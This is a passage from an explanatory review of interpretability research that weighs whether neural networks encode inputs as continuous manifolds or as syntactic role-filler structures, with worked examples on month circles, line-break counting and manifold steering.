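# Continuous Manifolds and Syntactic Structure in Neural Networks, and Which of Them Gradient Descent Learns

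## Two ways a network could represent structured things

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, represent what they process as lists of numbers. Researchers disagree about how training organises those lists. Some think a network places its inputs on smooth curves and surfaces, where similar inputs sit close together and a small step changes the meaning slightly. Others think it builds its encodings from discrete parts and rules for combining them, as a grammar builds sentences from words. Linguists, logicians and programmers have mostly described their subjects in terms of parts and rules, while the arithmetic inside a network looks better suited to smooth surfaces. But networks now do very well at language, logic and code, so either the arithmetic can represent more structure than it seems to, or those subjects need less structure than their usual descriptions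 suggest.

### Activations, layers and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a large table of adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative results to zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Any list of n numbers is a vector, and one can treat it as a point in n-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Distance, angle and direction have the same meaning in the 4,096 dimensions of a mid-sized language model as on a sheet of paper. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one such vector per token from layer to layer. From here on, *representation* means the vector of activations that encodes an input, or part of one, at some layer.

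Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, which for a language model is how badly it predicts the next token. Gradient descent computes which small change to all the weights would lower the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats with fresh examples, often millions of times. Each step replaces the weights w by w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L its slope with respect to the weights and η a small step size. The procedure contains no instructions about months or verbs. People specify "how models learn, but not what they learn", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

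Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data equally well. Suppose every round object in a training set is red and every red object is round. A rule about shape and a rule about colour then make identical predictions on that data, but different predictions for a green ball. Which rule the trained network follows depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. So what a network can represent, what researchers have found in trained networks, and what training prefers are three separate questions. A mathematical proof can answer the first and leave the other two open. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) notes that "possibility does not imply preference" for transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

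### Points on a smooth surface

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close. In a manifold-like representation, inputs lie on a smooth curve or surface, and distance along it tracks similarity. The months of the year are the standard example. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models the vectors for the months form a circle, with December next to January, and the vectors for historical years form a smooth curve. On an ideal circle of months, moving a sixth of a turn adds two months from any starting month.

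Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make this idea precise in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as years on a line or hues on a colour wheel. The feature has a faithful manifold if a continuous, reversible map takes each value to a direction in activation space. If the similarity of two nearby directions also falls off smoothly with the distance between their values, then the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. As a check, they ordered the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by position along the curve. The rank correlation with the true order exceeded 0.99.

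A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A mountain road bends through three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a kilometre marker is enough to locate a car on it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count of characters in a line of text along a one-dimensional curve that twists through six dimensions. The twisting is useful because a later layer that only multiplies and adds can recover little more than the value itself from a straight segment, but can recover richer functions of the value from a curve with more bends in more dimensions, as Modell and colleagues explain.

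Researchers have also estimated the intrinsic dimension of everything a layer represents. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives figures of roughly 5 to 38 for models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 entries, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models. These low figures are weak evidence for smooth surfaces, because an encoding built from a modest number of separate attributes would also occupy few dimensions.

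### Parts in positions

The other format is easiest to see in a syntax tree, the diagram linguists use for the structure of a sentence:

```
              sentence
             /        \
        subject     verb phrase
           |         /       \
         cats      verb     object
                    |          |
                  chase      dogs
```

The groups of words that form units in such a tree ("chase dogs", or the whole sentence) are its constituents. A position such as subject or object is a role, and the word or phrase that occupies it is the filler. A filler can have its own structure. If "cats that fear water" replaces "cats", the subject contains a smaller sentence. This is called nesting. Because it can repeat without limit, a finite set of words and rules yields an unlimited number of sentences, a property called productivity.

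Systematicity is a more modest property. Someone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) contrasts this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The paper uses this contrast to argue that minds are not neural networks of the kind popular at the time. A syntactic representation is an encoding built from reusable parts bound to structural positions, so that the same parts arranged differently mean something different.

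### The binding problem

The obvious way to encode several words in one vector is to add their vectors up. Take two-dimensional vectors for three words: cats = (2, 1), chase = (0, 3), dogs = (1, −1). Then

cats chase dogs = (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, −1) = (3, 3)

dogs chase cats = (1, −1) + (0, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 3)

Addition ignores order, so the two sentences get the same vector, and no later layer can recover from it who is chasing whom, however many dimensions it has. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same thing happens to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and to "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". The sum lacks binding, an operation that ties each filler to its role. The binding problem is the difficulty of supplying such an operation. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the problem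 arises because training fixes the weights of ordinary networks, and those weights largely determine where information flows, whereas binding has to happen afresh for each input.

There are simple remedies on paper. One is to transform each word's vector in a way that depends on its role before adding. Leave subjects and verbs as they are, and swap the two entries of any object:

cats chase dogs = (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (−1, 1) = (1, 5)

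dogs chase cats = (1, −1) + (0, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 4)

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys schemes for representing structure, including one that encodes an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By. A and B are fixed matrices, one per position, so swapping x and y generally changes the result. A two-dimensional vector is too small to recover three words from reliably, but with hundreds of dimensions and random rotations for A and B, a later layer can check for a given word in a given position with one dot product, though with some noise. Tensor product representations, which come from cognitive science, instead take the outer product of each filler vector with a vector for its role and sum the results.

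### Three grades of combinatorial structure

"Combinatorial" has several meanings, and arguments about networks often go wrong by switching between them. The least demanding is a factored representation, which keeps independent attributes in separate subspaces. An encoding of a coloured shape might hold colour in one set of directions and shape in another set orthogonal to it. Shai and colleagues consider data that several hidden processes generate together. The number of dimensions a network needs grows exponentially with the number of processes if it tracks every joint state, but only linearly if it tracks each process separately. With five processes that each have a three-dimensional state, the joint encoding varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. We subtract one because normalising a state vector removes one degree of freedom. The factored encoding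 loses information when the processes remain correlated given the observed tokens. It also has the binding problem when there are two objects, meaning that it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. A pink square beside a green circle activates the same colours and shapes as a green square beside a pink circle.

Binding fillers to reusable roles removes that confusion. A network could also tell the cat sentences apart by having one vector for cats-as-subject and another, unrelated one for cats-as-object, but then nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. It would also need 200,000 vectors for 10,000 words and 20 positions, while separate fillers and roles need only 10,020. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call the number of such atomic combinations "hopelessly large" for natural language.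 Philosophers call the reusability of fillers and roles role-filler independence: the role of agent is the same whether John or Mary fills it, and John is the same whichever role he fills. In *The Best Game in Town*, which defends the idea that thought has a language-like format, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum note that having discrete parts does not guarantee this independence, since an unordered set has discrete parts but no roles.

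Even reusable roles fail on a sentence with two clauses if the encoding is a flat list. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The list contains John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as patient (the one acted on), Sally as patient, a loving and a hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produces exactly the same list. Nested structure distinguishes the two sentences, because a whole clause, with its own roles already filled, can then fill a role in something larger. Wattenberg and Viégas show that matrices can also encode this structure. They encode each parent in a tree as M₁ times its left child plus M₂ times its right child, and apply the same rule at every level. A word that is the left child of a right child is then multiplied by M₂M₁, and one that is the right child of a left child by M₁M₂. These products differ for almost any pair of matrices, but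 not for the pair in the cat example. One of those matrices leaves a vector unchanged and the other swaps its entries, so the products are the same in either order, and that toy scheme could encode a flat sentence but not a tree.

An encoding with reusable roles counts as a syntactic representation even if it doesn't nest. Factored encodings do not count, and a lot of the evidence that people cite for "compositional structure" in networks is evidence for factoring.

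### Why a vector can be both

All of these encodings are vectors. A network that used nested roles would still have activations that vary continuously, so we can't tell whether a network uses nested roles from the fact that it computes with continuous numbers. One encoding can also mix formats. For example, the filler of a role such as "departure date" might itself be a point on a circle of dates. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single format for a whole network, because different components of a transformer perform different operations and so make different kinds of content available.

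Mallory adds that if the distances between a network's vectors mirror the distances between dates, the vector distances represent the date distances only if some later operation uses them. The same condition seems fair for syntax. An analyst may be able to reconstruct a tree from activations, but the network isn't using that tree as syntax unless something downstream depends on it. Much of the disagreement is about whether particular findings meet this condition.

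### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on network internals starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. An activation vector is then a weighted sum,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where each vᵢ is the direction for one feature and aᵢ says how strongly that feature is present. There can be more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, provided that only a few are active at once and their directions are nearly at right angles.

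The linear representation hypothesis is loosely defined. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses "linear" for three related claims: that a linear classifier can detect a concept, that pushing activations along a direction changes the output accordingly, and that the whole activation vector is an additive mixture of directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Models can represent weekdays and months as circles, which is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. The survey recommends stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature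 and one dataset.

The hypothesis is close to neutral between smooth surfaces and syntax. If it means that a representation is a plain sum of word or concept vectors, it describes an unordered set and faces the binding problem. Modell and colleagues use a multidimensional version in which each feature has its own small subspace and can vary within it, which allows for circles and curves. But a sum of filler-role products is also a sum of vectors, and Zhang and McCoy show that linear classifiers and additive word analogies would work on such an encoding much as they do on real networks. Evidence that a concept has a direction therefore doesn't favor either format.

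### What the evidence can show

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Researchers keep probes simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn to compute the property itself. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it or what shape the encoding has. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, could predict the character count almost perfectly with a linear probe, although the count lies on a twisted curve. A probe can also fail when the information is present, if the researcher describes the property differently from how the network encodes it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to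 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent.

*Sparse autoencoders* need no description in advance. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, and analysts inspect which inputs make each direction active. They return a list of separate features whatever format the network uses, so discrete features in the output are poor evidence of discrete parts in the network. A sparse autoencoder may cover a smooth curve with local detectors that each respond to one stretch, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that someone must then work out which detectors belong together. For ordered pairs of the form x + Ay, Wattenberg and Viégas predict that it will list every concept twice, once for each position, with no sign that the two entries are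 related.

Sparse autoencoders also favour features with high variance, because they learn by reconstructing activations, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) observes. In an experiment in *Representation biases* (2025), a small network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy and linear, the other hard and highly nonlinear. Both mattered equally to its task, but the easy one accounted for about ten times as much of the variance in its activations. If syntactic structure is harder to compute, sparse autoencoders and similar methods will tend to understate it.

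*Causal interventions* directly test whether a network uses an encoding. The researcher edits the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the proposed encoding predicts. The vectors for the weekdays form a neat ring that became the textbook example of a manifold, but seven points can lie on a circle without the arcs between them meaning anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily around the ring at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The model's behaviour changed in steps, with small changes near each weekday and large ones in between. Points halfway between two days did not represent late in the day, either. Moving along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring shifted it by an hour or two. They conclude that the ring behaves more like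 seven discrete states than a continuous dial, though edits close to the output layer produced smoother changes.

Interventions also have limits. An edit can push activations to values they never take in normal use, where the network's behaviour may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a concept has several copies in different positions, the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the one that best controls it, so a failed edit does not prove that the network doesn't use the concept.

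*Behaviour on new inputs* can be studied without access to the internals, by testing for compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, one could train a network on text in which "cats" appears only as an object, then test it on "cats chase dogs". Failure would be strong evidence against reusable roles. Success would be harder to interpret. The network may have a subject role that any noun can fill, or it may only have a smooth surface on which "cats" lies so near "dogs", which often appeared as a subject in training, that it treats the two alike.

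## The case that networks learn continuous manifolds

On the manifold view, a trained network mirrors the continuous structure of whatever its data describe, and its layers compute by moving, bending and combining curved surfaces. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, sets out the view at length. The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, argues for it using the months of the year. January is close to February and December and far from July, so writers tend to mention neighbouring months in similar contexts. Exploiting that regularity helps a network predict an enormous amount of text with a limited number of weights, so the vectors for the months end up in a cycle. According to the post, "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", and trying to fully explain a network without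 them would be like trying to fully explain how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are.

The claim that networks learn continuous manifolds is about both what training produces and how networks compute. A plot in which the months form a circle isn't enough to establish either part. A study of line breaks provides the most detailed evidence that a language model computes with a curve. The mathematics of word counts provides the clearest explanation of why training produces curves.

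### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width. To predict where the next line break falls, a language model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. People can do this by looking at the text, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't include how many characters each token contains.

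In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic first published their study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the problem. They stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability, whatever the width. The researchers then averaged the activations at an early layer over all tokens with the same character count to get 150 mean vectors. The twisting curve in six dimensions runs through these means, and those dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance among them.

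A learned dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder has ten features that cover this curve. One is active when the count is between about 35 and 55, another between about 45 and 65, and so on, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Ten features can therefore reproduce all 150 positions, with only slight kinks in the curve. The features resemble place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when the animal is at a particular spot.

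To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt that stops 42 characters into a line of about 50, where the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. They subtracted the mean vector for 42 characters and added the mean for another count. They changed only the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This switched the model between breaking the line and writing the word. In another test, they deleted the subspace. The model's error rose sharply where the correct next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere, so the model seems to use the subspace mainly to predict line breaks.

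#### Rotating one curve against another

The model also has to compare the count with the line width, which it encodes on a similar curve at each line break. It does this in attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's vector by another matrix to get a key. It then takes the most information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

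Before a head acts, the directions for a count and a width of the same size, for example 60 characters, have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Certain heads, which the paper calls boundary heads, raise the highest similarity between a count and a width to almost 1, and they align each count with a slightly larger width. Such a head therefore attends strongly to the last line break just when the current line is nearly full.

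A simplified version shows why this takes more than one dimension. Suppose a count of i sits at angle iθ on a circle and a width of k sits at angle kθ, with θ small enough that 150 characters stay within one turn. The dot product of the two vectors is cos((k − i)θ). If a head first rotates the counts forward by 5θ, the dot product becomes cos((k − i − 5)θ), which peaks when five characters remain. The same rotation works for widths of 40 and 140. If the two quantities were plain numbers on a line, a head could do little more than multiply them. The product would keep growing as either number grew, with no peak at any particular gap.

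The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe, it is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others.

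In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in subspaces almost at right angles to each other, along curves that bend only moderately. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a place where the line should break against one where it shouldn't about 91 per cent of the time.

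The researchers also used the mechanism to make the model fail. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where one might want to restart the count. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt, the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model stopped predicting the break. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters. This confirms the role of the heads, though it doesn't test whether the curvature matters.

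#### Why the curve ripples

A straight line or a set of 150 perpendicular directions would be simpler than a curve twisting through six dimensions. On a line, neighboring counts must be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, so with 150 counts, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first. Networks handle such a range badly, partly because they repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length. Perpendicular directions would keep the counts apart but take up 150 dimensions. They would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error in the count would do as much harm as a large one.

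A curve folded into a few dimensions avoids both problems. Neighbouring counts get similar vectors, distant ones get different vectors, and all the vectors have about the same length. But there is some interference. As two counts move apart, their similarity drops below zero, then rises above it again, and continues in shrinking ripples. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripples from a simulation with no language in it. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the rest. This shows that crowding is enough to produce ripples, but not that training balances these particular pressures.

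The geometric account covers only the numerical part of the task. To explain the rest, such as how the model predicts that the next word is "aluminum", the researchers relied entirely on discrete features. They also regard the ten features as a true description of the character count, though a more complicated one than the curve.

### Why word statistics put the months on a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain why training would produce such curves. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The quantity

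Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is zero if the two words meet as often as chance would have it, positive if they meet more often, and at most 2. Training such a model by gradient descent comes close to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table M as well as possible.

With a limited number of dimensions, the best fit keeps the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each coordinate of a word's vector is that word's value in one eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. So we can predict the shape that the words will form from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M.

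The key assumption is that M depends only on the interval between two months. December and February then have the same entry as June and August. This fits the counts from Wikipedia well. For a small worked case, take every second month, and let the entry halve with each further two months of separation (the numbers are invented):

```
        Feb   Apr   Jun   Aug   Oct   Dec
Feb     0.8   0.4   0.2   0.1   0.2   0.4
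Apr     0.4   0.8   0.4   0.2   0.1   0.2
Jun     0.2   0.4   0.8   0.4   0.2   0.1
Aug     0.1   0.2   0.4   0.8   0.4   0.2
Oct     0.2   0.1   0.2   0.4   0.8   0.4
Dec     0.4   0.2   0.1   0.2   0.4   0.8
```

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. Take the cosine wave that completes one cycle a year, (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½), and multiply it by the first two rows:

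February: 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9

April: 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.45

The results are 0.9 times the wave's values of 1 and ½, and the other four rows work out the same way, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The matching sine wave, (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87), has the same eigenvalue because M is the same whichever month comes first. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 2.1, but it moves every month by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape. Waves with two or three cycles a year have eigenvalues of 0.3.

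Scaling the cosine and sine waves to unit length and multiplying by √0.9 gives each month its two main coordinates:

| Month | Cosine coordinate | Sine coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0.55 | 0 |
| April | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| June | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| August | −0.55 | 0 |
| October | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| December | 0.27 | −0.47 |

These points form a regular hexagon, in calendar order, on a circle of radius 0.55. The faster waves add smaller movements, of size 0.32 and 0.22, in three more dimensions. Karkada and colleagues identify faster waves like these with the ripples other researchers had seen in plots of model activations.

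In general, for N equally spaced words whose entry at separation d is C(d), the wave with n cycles has the eigenvalue

λₙ = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/N), summed over d from 0 to N − 1.

If C falls off smoothly with distance, as it does for months and years, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so a model with few dimensions keeps those waves. Because years don't wrap around, a similar derivation gives them an open curve. The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a year from a curve, since enough waves of different frequencies add up to nearly a straight line.

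The predicted shapes match both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The curve for historical years departs from the prediction with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't follow the same pattern as the others.

#### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but Karkada and colleagues instead edited the table, setting every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. Deleting the sentences would also have changed the counts for every other word in them. The researchers then built 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000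 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the erased entries.

This happens because the rest of the vocabulary also carries information about the seasons. "Ski" appears with December more than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so each month's position follows from its relations with such words. When the researchers reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Mathematically, the eigenvalues associated with the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so it has little effect in a large vocabulary.

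This result is unusually strong support for the manifold view because it concerns what training finds, not just what a network could represent. But the proof covers only word embeddings, and its extension to language models rests on the observed match. It also has little bearing on syntax. The counts ignore word order, so a model that learns from M alone can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The theorem shows that gradient descent finds curves when the data contain a continuous variable and the model learns only from pairs of words. It leaves open whether gradient descent would learn a curve rather than a syntactic representation if both would work.

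The theory also does not favour continuous variables over discrete ones. In an extended version, words have both a season and binary attributes, such as singular or plural. The seasonal circle and the attributes then occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the representation is factored, and the circle is one of its factors.

### Steering along the curve

If a model's behaviour depends on the shape of a curve, moving its activations along the curve should have a different effect from moving them in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations over the questions with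 that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. The model gives a probability to every possible answer, and it tends to put the remaining probability on the right answer's neighbours. For example, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday when it answers Monday. The average outputs for the seven days therefore form their own loop.

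For each pair of answers, the researchers replaced the activations with 50 successive points from one average to the other and recorded the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the probability passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the question became more probable than any of the expected answers.

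| Task | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match with output distances, straight | Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | Departure from natural outputs, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The match columns give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve, before any intervention. The departure columns give the total distance of the steered outputs from the outputs the model produces without intervention, so lower is better. On average, the straight path's departure was 2.8 times the curved path's.

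Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path through the natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting paths lay closer to that curve than a straight line does. For weekdays the fit (R²) was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line, and for ages, the weakest case, it was 0.47 against 0.24. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the shapes in activation space and output space didn't have to agree, since a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output.

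The researchers found the same contrast in a small network they trained to predict the next frame in video of a car in a valley. Its activations for the car's position lay on a curve that folds back on itself. When they moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted frame climbed the hill smoothly. When they took the straight path instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

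These experiments show clearly that straight-line steering can push a model into states it never normally reaches, but they are weaker evidence that the model treats weekdays as a continuum. The fitted curve runs through the average for each day, so steering along it from Monday to Friday is almost certain to produce Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday on the way. Seven separate points visited in order would give the same sequence. The better test is how behaviour changes between those points. Gupta and colleagues found in the same model that early edits change it in steps, and only edits close to the output change it more smoothly. Layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, and by then the activations may have taken on the shape of the answer probabilities, whatever shape the model used to work out the answer.

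### Curves that a model has but does not use

A model can also place a quantity on a curve without using most of the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, as in other models, but swapping only their component along a single direction was enough to change which number the model chose.

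They traced the comparison through the network. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ and simply add:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that turn them into lengths. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, where a straight line separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger. Individual neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results. This is much like the last step of the line-breaking task, where Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. In that task, too, the rotating curves do only part of the comparison.

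Work on a much smaller network made it clearer what the rest of the curve is for. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer model to read a sequence of numbers between 1 and 1,000 and report the largest so far. The model's vectors for these numbers formed a curve. One direction, with 70 per cent of the variance, encoded a number's size, and the remaining dimensions encoded which number it was.

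The researchers then edited one number in a sequence by replacing part of its vector with the same part of a larger number's vector. When they replaced only the size component, the model kept reporting the original number after a bigger one appeared in the sequence, at 40 per cent of the positions where this could happen. When they replaced everything except the size component, the model reported the larger number instead of the original at 92 per cent of positions, but stopped at the usual point. Each edit barely affected the operation that the other changed.

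They contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which a manifold works as a single object and interventions must follow its shape, with a "clay-like" view, in which each operation flattens the manifold in whatever way suits that operation. They claim only that the clay-like arrangement is possible and that a minimal model learns it, not that it is common in large models. Thomas Fel is an author of both number studies and of the manifold steering paper, so this is a correction from within the same camp. It weakens the claim that networks compute by manipulating curves, but not the evidence that the curves exist. Whether networks compute this way seems to depend on the operation. For addition, Goodfire reports a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that operates on circular representations of numbers.

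### Whether the tasks were too convenient

The main objection to the manifold view is that its best examples are things that already lie on a line or a circle. Months form a cycle, and years, ages and character counts run in order. A network that handles them well has to encode their order somehow, so finding a curve there is little evidence of how it encodes "the girl loves John". The view's defenders concede part of this. Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose simple, well-defined domains in which the possible answers are the concept itself, and that nobody has yet tried the method on abstract concepts such as refusal or flattery. For those, they add, the right unit might be a combination of several geometric structures, or something else altogether. Gurnee and colleagues say their approach is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows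 how to parametrise.

One reply is that curves also turn up when nobody chooses the concept in advance. Goodfire's automatic procedure collects features from a sparse autoencoder, each of which captures only a fragment of a manifold, and looks for the shape that a group of them spans. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that the richness of the results in Llama 3.1 8B surprised even the researchers. One curve the procedure has found in language models orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire", which few people would have thought to look for. But rhyme comes in degrees, so this is another example of a continuous concept on a curve, and it leaves open how networks represent concepts that aren't continuous.

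Wurgaft and colleagues also used a task whose geometry the model can't have learned from its training data. They laid out arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Over the prompt, the activations for the words came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row and hardly affected the column, and moving along the other did the opposite. The correlation between distances on the sheet and distances in the outputs was 0.99, and it was the same when the words were laid out on a cylinder.

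So the curves don't come only from the way people write about months. But the grid is also a spatial layout, and the word-statistics explanation may still apply. Karkada and colleagues suggest that in such tasks a model effectively computes how often words occur together in the prompt, because words on neighbouring squares keep appearing together.

A more theoretical reply is that a network can use a manifold to represent functions over a space, such as the value or probability of each position in an environment. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) study these functions in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. They prove that the way a network embeds the space in its activations fully determines which ones a linear readout can recover, and they present evidence that transformers learn such features. This extends the manifold view from single quantities to beliefs and plans, provided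 these are about some space.

None of these replies deals with binding. Most of the tasks don't require the model to track which filler occupies which role. Comparing two numbers comes closest, because Qwen first computes whether the larger number is in the first or second position and then retrieves its value. It keeps the two numbers apart by giving each position its own direction. This is nearly the Ax + By scheme for ordered pairs, and it doesn't use the curve on which the numbers lie.

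## The case that networks learn implicit symbol structures

According to a second view of what networks learn, a network that does well at language, logic or code has learned to encode symbols bound to positions, although its designers gave it only vectors and a training procedure. This would explain how a network distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which curves and surfaces don't explain. The argument for expecting networks to learn symbols is much older than the evidence, and its inventors meant it as an attack on neural networks.

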